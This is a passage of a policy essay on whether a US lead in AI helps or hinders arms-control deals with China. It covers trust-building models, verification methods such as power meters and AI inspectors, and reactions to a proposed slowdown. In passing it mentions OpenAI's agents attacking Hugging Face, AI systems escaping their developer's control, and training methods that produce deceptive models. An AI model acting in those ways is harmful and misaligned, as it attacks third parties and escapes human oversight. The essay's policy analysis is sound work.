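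Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the newest American models on cyber tasks, such as writing code to exploit a software flaw. The cyber result matters more for leverage, because an American lead in building websites is unlikely to win concessions from China.

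The gap has probably narrowed since early 2025. The British institute estimated then that open models were six to ten months behind, and later revised this to four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in test scores in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. These percentages are hard to convert into months because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

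The evidence seems to put the lead over China at about six months, and longer in cybersecurity than in ordinary coding. Mowshowitz points out that "the months are denser now", meaning that each one brings more progress. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead is about three times as capable, and one two years ahead about 28 times. A two-year lead could therefore frighten Beijing much more than today's does. Both supporters and critics of the idea that a larger lead makes agreement more likely can cite that fear.

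The institute thinks such a lead is possible. By its count, the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, although the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much as China does. Smuggling, cloud services and approved sales account for much of the difference. Tighter controls could raise this advantage to well over 100 times, but the institute expects that to add only several months to the lead. It cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more months. Chhabra thought the lead would be about 18 months without distillation. These figures come largely from companies that want the government to act. The institute describes a lead of over two years as the best case.

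How many months China is behind may matter less than how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which is the question Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The distinction also matters for bargaining, because Washington can threaten to cut off what China gets from America but not what China produces itself.

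### The talks of 2024 to 2026

The US and China began official talks on AI under President Biden, meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks on AI resumed under Trump in September 2026, when the two countries' trade negotiators discussed it just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

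The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that both countries would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

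Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. Three days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in another Reuters story, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026), thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits, while Xi had strengthened his position.

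Supporters of the leverage argument can count some of this as evidence, since Beijing reportedly feared Anthropic's Mythos model, and the new talks began within months of its appearance. But China has agreed only to talk, to report accidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, all of which it might have wanted anyway. It has not accepted any limit on training or any inspection, so the agreements do not look like the concession in the fourth step of the argument.

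The timing also doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory well. On most estimates the lead was smaller in 2026 than in 2024, yet the two governments agreed to more. This doesn't show that a smaller lead helps, because the trade truce had also improved relations, Trump wanted successful summits, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. But the talks do show that modest agreements don't require a lead of 12 to 24 months.

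The leverage argument tends to leave out whether the leading country wants a deal. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The coalition plans assume that Washington would use some of its lead for safety and diplomacy, but a president who thinks he is winning may prefer to keep all of it.

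### Preparing for a deal while extending the lead

The Institute for Progress recommends both extending the US lead and negotiating with China. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The institute is not convinced that slowing down is necessary yet, but it wants the option to exist. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States "more time and leverage", and supports stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. It also wants Washington to use the new dialogue with China to write common guidelines for managing sudden jumps in AI capability, and to start discussing how each side would check on the other.

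Its reason for talking to China is that the lead may not last. China could steal an American model, which would erase most of the lead at once. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability may also be falling by a factor of ten or more every year, so dangerous capabilities will spread eventually, whoever gets them first.

The technology for checking is immature, and the institute counts barely 50 people in the world working on it. It describes four main approaches:

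- **Power meters** in data centres could help to distinguish training a model from running one, because the two draw electricity in different patterns.
- **Secure features in chips** could report how someone is using them without revealing private data.
- **Spot checks** would run a small sample of a data centre's work again to see whether the results match.
- **AI inspectors** would examine sensitive records, report only whether the other side had kept the agreement, and then have their memory wiped.

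None of these would reveal hidden data centres, so intelligence agencies would have to look for them. The institute proposes a public–private consortium to develop the technology, with prizes for teams that can cheat on a mock agreement without being caught. It concedes that American government involvement might make other countries trust the results less, but thinks speed matters more. That seems a mistake if China has to believe the readings. Inviting Chinese engineers to help break the early versions might be worth some delay.

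Inspection can show Beijing that the United States is keeping an agreement this year, but not that it will keep it in three years, when it may be much stronger. Inspection therefore does not necessarily solve the commitment problem. It helps more if the agreement limits how fast either side's AI improves, because that also limits the shift in power that makes the American promise hard to believe.

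Scher, Abecassis and colleagues take this to its conclusion in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than many recent models used, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site.

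They acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead. They also think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Their plan addresses the commitment problem better than the coalition's does, because neither side would expect to be at the other's mercy later. But they admit that no government currently has the political will to adopt it, and that the country that is ahead has the most to lose.

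The institute's combination is more practical, and its two halves are easier to reconcile than they look. Washington could tighten controls now and say which verified limits would lead it to relax them, much as NATO linked its missiles to negotiations in 1979. The institute's report doesn't propose such an offer. Without it, Beijing would see the controls tighten while American officials asked to install meters in its data centres, and it might reasonably suspect the meters were meant to help enforce the controls.

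### What would separate the two theories

The two theories predict different Chinese responses if the lead grows and Washington offers nothing new. If the leverage argument is right, Beijing should start accepting burdensome limits, such as outside monitoring of its largest data centres, and become more eager to buy whatever American chips it can get. If the commitment argument is right, Beijing should spend more on its own chips, use its control of rare earths more readily and put off any binding limit until it has caught up or received a guarantee. More summits and hotlines would fit both theories, so they would not be evidence for either.

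The coming year could provide this test if the new chip rules and the action against distillation widen the gap, as Ahmed's article suggests they might. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but that is probably too soon for a wider gap to have changed Beijing's calculations. An AI accident could make the result hard to interpret, because it might frighten both governments into an agreement whatever the size of the lead.

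A cleaner test would keep the US lead about the same and change what the United States guarantees China. For example, the United States might accept inspections of its own military AI projects, or commit by treaty to lift particular chip controls under stated conditions. If China then agreed to monitoring it had previously refused, the lack of a guarantee would have been the obstacle. If China still refused, and agreed only after falling another year behind, Anthropic would have been right that a larger lead gives the United States more leverage.

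## Whether a company that seeks a lead can also reassure

A guarantee is useful only if Beijing believes it. Amodei and Altman cannot give one on behalf of the United States, but Chinese leaders can still draw conclusions from what Anthropic and OpenAI say and do. They see both the safety reports and the campaign for tighter chip controls.

### Safety, capability and intent

China might want reassurance about whether American AI systems are safe, how capable they are, or what the American government intends to do with them. A company's calls for a wider lead affect these three questions very differently.

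Seeking a lead over China damages a company's credibility least on safety. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and spread across the internet, Chinese and American companies would both suffer, so an American company has little reason to lie about a danger it has discovered. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) explains that cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when two people are arranging where to meet. Beijing could reasonably take seriously a warning from Anthropic that some training method produces deceptive models. A claim that Anthropic's own models are safe deserves more caution, because it also helps to sell them.

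However, proof of safety would do little to reassure a Chinese general, because a model that reliably obeys its owner is a better weapon than one that sometimes doesn't. If American companies solved the control problem, Beijing could worry less about accidents but would have more reason to worry about American intentions.

A company that wants a lead in AI capability has reasons both to understate and to overstate that lead. It may stress how close China is when it asks Washington for tighter controls, and how far ahead it is when it talks to investors. Chinese engineers can correct some of this by testing released models, if necessary through foreign accounts, but they can't test a model as restricted as Mythos. Even accurate information might not reassure Beijing. Proof that Anthropic's unreleased models were two years ahead of anything in China would alarm it.

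Calls for a lead do the most damage to reassurance about intent, because they advise the American government on how to treat China. A company can't undo this damage by itself, but it might help a government make its reassurances believable. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders who each need to convince the other that they won't cheat on an agreement. In this model, if companies under intense competition make expensive changes because they expect the agreement to happen, a leader with good intentions can reveal those intentions just by announcing that he will cooperate.

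In AI, the equivalent might be a company redesigning its data centres for inspection, or cancelling a large training run, because the president had said a treaty was coming. Beijing could see the company spending the money. So far the companies' biggest investments, such as OpenAI's Stargate, have been bets on building more.

### Kydd's account of trust

Andrew Kydd developed the standard model of how rivals come to trust each other. Each state in the model is either trustworthy or exploitative. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, as in the stag hunt. An exploitative state has the opposite preference, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows only its own type, and "trust" is the probability it gives to the other being trustworthy.

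Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with numerical payoffs. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other side exploits it. An exploitative state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 1 if both sides cooperate and 2 if it exploits a cooperative partner.

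Let *t* be the probability that a trustworthy state assigns to its partner being trustworthy, and suppose that a trustworthy partner would cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, and refusing is worth *t*, so cooperating is better only if *t* is above one half. If two trustworthy states each put *t* at 0.4, both will refuse, although both would have preferred a deal.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) proposes beginning with a smaller step. Trustworthy and exploitative states lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only an exploitative state gives up a gain by not exploiting the other side. A trustworthy state is therefore more willing to risk cooperating, and reassurance depends on this difference. The first step must be big enough that an exploitative state won't take it to set up a bigger betrayal later, but small enough that a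 trustworthy state will risk it.

Kydd argued that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at the start. This is correct within the model, but the range of suitable steps can be narrow. With the payoffs from Yoder and Haynes's experiment and starting trust of one third, the first step works if its stakes are between about 0.67 and 2 times the later stakes. With starting trust of one tenth, they must be between 0.2 and 0.25 times the later stakes. A real government could easily miss a range that narrow.

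To test whether people behave as the model predicts, Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, to play the two-round game at Purdue University for small sums of money. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was a third, a half or two thirds. The researchers varied the stakes of the first round and asked players after that round to guess their partner's type.

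Cooperation was indeed better evidence of trustworthiness when more was at stake. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round after a first round with moderate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts.

But players cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, especially when initial trust was low. When it was one third, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are not much like the Chinese leadership, but unlike governments, they knew the exact odds and could not misread their partner's move.

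Trust between the United States and China seems to be low, at least among the public. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* reports that the share of Chinese people who regard the United States as a national security threat rose from 61% in the summer of 2025 to 73% in the next survey, which ended in January 2026. In the same research, 71% thought the two countries had common interests in global security, which gives some reason for hope. Only 31% saw American political values as a threat, so Amodei's hopes for democracy in China may bother ordinary people less than they bother the Communist Party. Nobody outside the leadership knows how likely Xi thinks it is that the United States is acting in good faith.

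### What a campaign does to belief

A example with made-up figures helps to show how a company's campaign for a lead affects trust. Suppose China is considering a deal to limit AI. If it accepts, it gains 2 if the other side honours the deal and loses 3 if the other side exploits it. If it refuses, it gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side would honour the deal, accepting is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3. China should accept only if *p* is above 0.6, and *p* starts at 0.4, so at first China should refuse.

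Beijing then sees an American company do three things. For the moment, assume that the company and its government are of the same type.

| What the company does | Probability if trustworthy | Probability if exploitative | China's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues safety statements | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Campaigns for a wider lead | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Accepts intrusive inspection | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

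The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 0.4 means odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in its row:

- Safety statements multiply them by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, which gives 0.75.
- The campaign multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, which gives 0.42.
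- Inspection multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.1, which gives 2.5, or a probability of 0.71.

The safety statements barely raise China's belief that the company is not exploitative, because an exploitative company would very probably issue them too. The campaign lowers that belief by more than the statements raise it. Inspection then brings it above 0.6, because few exploitative companies would accept inspection. Based on the statements and inspection alone, the belief would have reached 0.82.

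Campaigning does harm only because trustworthy companies are assumed to campaign with a probability of 0.5 and untrustworthy ones with a probability of 0.9. If both types campaigned with a probability of 0.9, China would learn nothing from the campaign and its belief would stay at 0.43. This is a serious possibility, because a company would want a lead whether it sincerely feared Chinese aggression or wanted America to dominate the world. If trustworthy companies campaigned with a probability of 0.8, the belief would fall only to 0.40, its starting value.

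The campaign's content therefore matters more than its existence. A trustworthy company and an exploitative one might both ask for chip controls, but the trustworthy one would be more likely to add what China could do to have them lifted, and the exploitative one would be more likely to hope for the collapse of the Chinese government. By this standard, Amodei's "eternal 1991", which the defensive case for a lead did not need, probably harmed trust more than his support for export controls did.

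The example also implies, implausibly, that a company could raise China's belief from 0.43 to 0.79 just by keeping quiet, if half of trustworthy companies but only a tenth of exploitative ones don't campaign. Once exploitative companies noticed how persuasive silence was, they would stop campaigning in public and lobby in private, and Beijing would soon learn to ignore silence. The figures for inspection are less fragile, because a company with something to hide would lose by accepting inspection even if everyone knew how persuasive it was.

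### Where the arithmetic fails

Multiplying the ratios together assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that once China knew the company's type, knowing about one action would not help it predict another. This can't be true of repeated statements, because a company willing to publish one safety statement will usually publish ten, so the other nine add almost no evidence. If China treated each of the ten as separate evidence, its belief would rise from 0.4 to 0.68, and the company would pass the threshold through statements alone.

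The campaign and the inspection may not be independent either. An exploitative company whose campaign had damaged its reputation in Beijing might accept inspection to repair it. If its probability of accepting rose from 0.1 to 0.3, China's final belief would be 0.45. Alternatively, a trustworthy company that had spent years warning about Chinese spies might be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors in. If its probability of accepting fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the final belief would be 0.56. China would refuse the deal in both cases.

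The most doubtful assumption is that the company and the government are of the same type. If they match only 70% of the time, China's belief that the government would honour the deal would be just 0.52 after the same three actions. Even if China became certain that the company was trustworthy, its belief about the government would rise only to 0.61, barely enough for a deal. Given how often the Trump administration has disagreed with Anthropic, 70% may be too high.

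### When a hawk is easier to believe

People often say that only Nixon could go to China, because with his long anti-communist record, few Americans could accuse him of being soft when he went to Beijing in 1972. Kenneth Schultz developed this idea in a 2005 article on whether hawks or doves are better placed to risk peace. Voters can't easily judge whether a concession to a rival is wise, and they may suspect that a dove would make it whether or not it was. When a hawk makes it, they have more reason to think that the circumstances justify it.

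If this applies to companies, Amodei's support for a lead might make his calls for restraint more convincing. An activist who has always wanted to stop AI will call for a slowdown regardless of the evidence, so the same advice is more informative when it comes from someone who wants America to win and whose company makes money from faster progress.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea in survey experiments. They described an American president, either a hawk or a dove, who either kept the existing policy towards China or made a peaceful gesture. They then told respondents whether China had responded with friendship or taken advantage of the United States. According to a summary on the political science site Good Authority, making the gesture raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points but of a hawk by only 12.

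The hawk's 23-point advantage persisted whether the gesture succeeded or failed. Mattes and Weeks found that voters had more confidence in a peace policy when a hawk pursued it, and were more likely to see a hawk who made such a gesture as a moderate. But the experiments covered only presidents and American opinion. They suggest that a hawkish executive could help win support for a deal in Washington, but they did not test how Beijing would view it.

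Foreigners seem to react differently. In two surveys in 2021, researchers asked 4,575 American adults about a fictional Russian president who was closing military bases in the Arctic. When the United States was stronger there and he closed one of seven bases, about 30% of respondents wanted to close American bases in return if he was known as a hawk, and support was 16 points higher if he was known as a dove. Respondents were also much more likely to believe that the dove really wanted peace. Bigger gestures did not significantly reduce the hawk's disadvantage.

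The version in which Russia was stronger in the Arctic put the United States in a position closer to China's in AI. When Russia closed one base of nine, only about 18% of respondents wanted to respond in kind, and the Russian president's reputation made almost no difference. When he closed seven of the nine, which gave the United States the advantage, support rose to 44%. If Chinese people are at all similar, a coalition could do little to reassure them with small concessions that left its superiority intact, and would have to give up some of its lead.

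### A biased messenger

Kydd's 2003 article on mediators gives another reason to think that bias can help. A mediator often has to persuade one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. Kydd argues that a neutral mediator who only wants to prevent a war would say this whether or not it was true. The listener should therefore believe the warning only if it comes from someone who is partly on the listener's side, because such a person would have been glad to report that no concession was necessary.

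Kydd gives two examples. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied that the British would not fight, and Haig later admitted that he sympathised with Britain. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. Russian officials told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milošević could believe Russia because it sympathised with Serbia. He acknowledges that other scholars doubt whether Russia was still on Milošević's side by then, or whether the threat of invasion mattered.

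In Beijing, Amodei would be in Haig's position. If he told Chinese leaders that America would soon be far ahead and that China should accept a deal while it could, they would expect him to say so even if it were false. The people best placed to convince them would be Chinese scientists who had examined American models and would have preferred to find nothing to worry about.

In Washington, by contrast, Amodei's hawkishness would make it hard to dismiss him as a friend of Beijing if he told the president that China's fears were genuine or that some Chinese proposal was worth accepting. His hawkishness would then help persuade Americans to offer something, but it would not help persuade China to trust the offer.

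He could also tell Beijing things that go against his own interests, for example that American safeguards are inadequate or that a particular export control no longer serves any purpose. Such statements would be much harder to explain as self-serving. Exploitative companies would rarely make them, so the ratio from the earlier example would be high. Chinese analysts might still see a hidden motive, as they did when they took Anthropic's warnings about its own technology for marketing.

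### Hostile words

In September 2026 Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, made a different objection to Amodei's campaign. His letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), criticised the language of Amodei's latest essay. Falcucci thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". He accepted that the arguments for export controls might be sound, but thought putting them first would leave politicians less room to compromise. He would have started with what both sides stand to lose.

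Falcucci cited a study showing that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against a common threat. He did not name the study, but his description closely fits *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025). In late 2018, Ghosn and Bayram recruited 1,000 Americans for an experiment about a fictional senator, John Ramsey. Ramsey had opposed working with Iran, but after a briefing from military and intelligence chiefs, he supported it to defeat the terrorist group ISIS.

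Ghosn and Bayram varied the senator's party, Republican or Democrat, and his past statements about Iran. Some respondents read that he had ruled out cooperation with Iran under any circumstances. Others read that he had called its government a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared an agreement with Iran to one with the devil.

On a scale from 1 to 4, average support for working with Iran was 2.85 when a Republican senator simply opposed it and 2.45 when he used the harsher language. The estimated share of respondents who strongly supported cooperation fell from 20% to 9%, and the share who strongly opposed it rose from 7% to 16%. When the senator was a Democrat, each share changed by only about four percentage points.

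This is decent evidence that vilifying an enemy makes it harder to win support for a later change of course, but it applies only loosely to Amodei. Many political scientists would accept calling China's government authoritarian, which is much milder than calling it the devil. The senator initially opposed cooperation in both versions of the experiment, so Ghosn and Bayram measured the effect of the insults, not of opposition or criticism in general. Respondents also already had strong feelings about Iran. And, as Falcucci noted, the experiment studied the public, not leaders.

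This result and Mattes and Weeks's finding can both be true, even though Republicans, whom Americans usually regard as more hawkish, were penalized more. A politician with a record of toughness is more credible when he supports a compromise, but if he has called the other side evil, he has given people a reason to reject the compromise. An executive who wants to keep a deal possible could therefore argue for strict controls without claiming that China can never be a partner.

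The damage would mainly be to Amodei's own plans. Any agreement with China would need American support, and a treaty would also need the Senate's consent. If his warnings convinced voters that China was too dangerous to deal with, those voters would be harder to win over later, even if Beijing had ignored his wording.

### From statements to inspection

A company that wants the Chinese government to believe it can rely less on its own word and more on things others can check. Its options differ mainly in how much the government would have to accept without checking.

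| Measure | What China has to take on trust | What China could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Everything | What the company wants people to think |
| Published risk report | That the company ran the right tests and left out nothing important | How the company judges its own models |
| Outside evaluator | That the evaluator is independent and saw enough | Whether the company's account is accurate |
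| Inspection China can check itself | That nothing important is hidden elsewhere | Whether the company is keeping to agreed limits |

Statements come last because a company can make them whether or not it means them. A published risk report is somewhat better because it contains specific claims, and outsiders can repeat some of the tests on models that the company has released. A company that sells shares also runs a legal risk if it misleads investors about its products. But the company still chooses which dangers to test for and which results to publish, and nobody in China can repeat a test on an unreleased model.

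Outside evaluators remove some of that discretion, and Anthropic's plan to embed them in the company would remove more. A report by METR on what OpenAI's agents did is more credible than OpenAI's own account, because METR doesn't sell the agents. Such reports may still not reassure Beijing, because most of the evaluators with good access are American or British, and they usually depend on the company's permission. By Kydd's reasoning, even a neutral evaluator who cared only about preventing a race might have a motive to slant its findings. A Chinese evaluator who reported that an American model was less dangerous than people in Beijing feared would be more persuasive than a Western or neutral one.

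Evaluators can say a good deal about whether a model is safe and what it can do, but very little about what the American government will do with it. Calls for a lead undermine reassurance most on that last question.

Inspection that China could check for itself requires the least trust, but only if its intrusiveness is about right. Kydd's model applies directly. Every American company would refuse to hand China a copy of its AI model, and every company would agree to a guided tour, so neither demand would help Beijing tell the honest companies from the rest. An intermediate demand, such as power meters that China had helped to design, might do so. An honest company would lose little by accepting the meters, while a company planning a secret training run would have to move it or give it up.

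A company could not offer inspection by itself. After its June order against Anthropic, Washington would hardly let Chinese inspectors into a data centre without a formal agreement. Needing the US government's approval would make inspection slower to arrange but more informative, because China would learn something about the government's intentions as well as the company's.

Governments find intrusive inspections uncomfortable even when they have asked for them. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine describe the making of the INF Treaty as "accepting vulnerability". American negotiators had wanted very intrusive inspections, but they narrowed their demands after Moscow agreed to them, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same rights at sensitive American sites.

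The final treaty did let Soviet inspectors watch the gates of a factory in Magna, Utah, for up to 13 years, while Americans did the same at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. The Utah factory belonged to Hercules, a private company that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the missiles the treaty abolished. The Soviet government did not need to trust Hercules or like its opinions, because Soviet inspectors could see what left the factory.

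## The slowdown plan of September 2026 as a test

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked American AI companies to slow down and Washington to slow Chinese companies even more. Officials and commentators in both countries replied within days. The essay is only one case, but it is a fairly direct test of whether a company can seek a lead over China and reassure China at the same time.

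### The weeks before the essay

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By mid-September nearly 1,400 had signed, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Leicht and Singer think such tools matter because trust is scarce, so a company that promises to slow down needs a way to prove that it has. Amodei took his title from the employees' phrase.

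OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month, and Amodei thought every frontier company should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack. His other reason for writing was that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced his post, which had 172 million views by then. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, and Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

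In January, Amodei thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would continue regardless, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. In September he still expected them to continue, so to recommend a slowdown he needed another way to stop China from overtaking. The essay's China measures are meant to provide one.

### The three steps

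Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, for example from METR, the access of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
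2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help with some of this, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

For the third step, Amodei had several possible agreements in mind, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could also require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei thought such a limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and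 compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

The comparison with SALT I helps Amodei's case less than it seems to. The agreement let the Soviet Union keep more land-based launchers than the United States had. A limit on the pace of AI development, if both sides obeyed it, would preserve whatever gap existed when they signed, and Amodei wants that gap to be wide.

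Nobody had settled what the companies would limit, either. Leicht and Singer mention several options, including model capabilities, the compute used for research, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. China would need to know what the limit covered before it could check compliance.

### How much of the lead to spend

Amodei argued that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If the companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and put national security at risk.

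His earlier essays left open how much of the lead he would use for safety. Under the slowdown plan, he would use all of it if necessary. But the lead is only about six months, and he hoped for an extra year or two of work on alignment. The rest of the time would have to come from China also slowing down or from the United States holding China back.

Amodei wanted the US government to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling, remote access to data centres outside China, and unauthorised distillation. He also wanted AI companies to improve their security. Anthropic had asked for most of this in May. If the measures worked, he expected them to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

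A simple calculation shows how effective the controls must be for this to work. Suppose the lead is six months of progress at today's pace, and each side then moves at some fraction of that pace.

| American speed | Chinese speed | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | Gone after 12 months |
| Half | Three quarters | Gone after 24 months |
| Half | Half | Stays at six months |
| Half | One quarter | Grows to nine months after a year |

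If American companies halved their speed, Chinese progress would have to fall by more than half for the lead to widen. Controls that leak as badly as the present ones would probably not slow it that much. With a milder American slowdown, the controls would not have to slow China as much, and Chinese companies that copy American models would slow down somewhat anyway if there were fewer new ones to copy. Even so, if American companies use months of their lead for safety work, their lead shrinks by those months.

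Beijing could help with this problem by also agreeing to limit how fast it develops AI. The controls are meant to provide the needed time if Beijing refuses, but they also give it a reason to refuse.

### Replies from China

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September, when a journalist asked about the essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

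The commerce ministry was probably not one of the critics, though it is often counted among them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry had called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony, and that it was treating a personal blog post as White House policy. She cites the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. But according to the newspaper's own report, the ministry made its remarks some days before the essay appeared, in response to American accusations that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale. The ministry was therefore replying to the US government, and its remarks are not evidence that Beijing mistakes Amodei's views for US policy.

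The Global Times also asked three Chinese experts about the essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's language "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile". He mainly argued that Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation while advocating restrictions meant to widen the American lead.

Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction, since NATO deployed missiles and negotiated about them at the same time. Xiang's argument would have been stronger if he had said that China was being asked to cooperate without being told what it would get in return.

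Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said Amodei wants to restrict Chinese access to American technology to protect Anthropic's advantage, because Chinese open-source models compete with the company on cost, performance and popularity among developers. This explanation fits the essay's request for action on distillation better than it fits the rest of the essay, since embedded evaluators and a speed limit would burden Anthropic too.

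Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics and AI research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, focused more on how companies benefit from fear. He argued that if people believe a technology will decide national security and the future of civilisation, its makers become "strategic infrastructure", which gives them more influence over policy, keeps out competitors and raises their valuations. But he warned that the long-term risks of AI still deserve to be taken seriously.

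### Replies from the United States

On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Amodei's hawkish critics in the United States complained that the plan would let China catch up, although Beijing had objected that it would hold China back.

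The hawks' charge would be right about a slowdown with no limit and no controls, but it is much weaker against Amodei's plan because he would end the slowdown before the lead ran out. Hawks could still reasonably doubt that anyone can measure a six-month lead accurately enough to know when to stop, particularly when estimates of the lead differ by several months.

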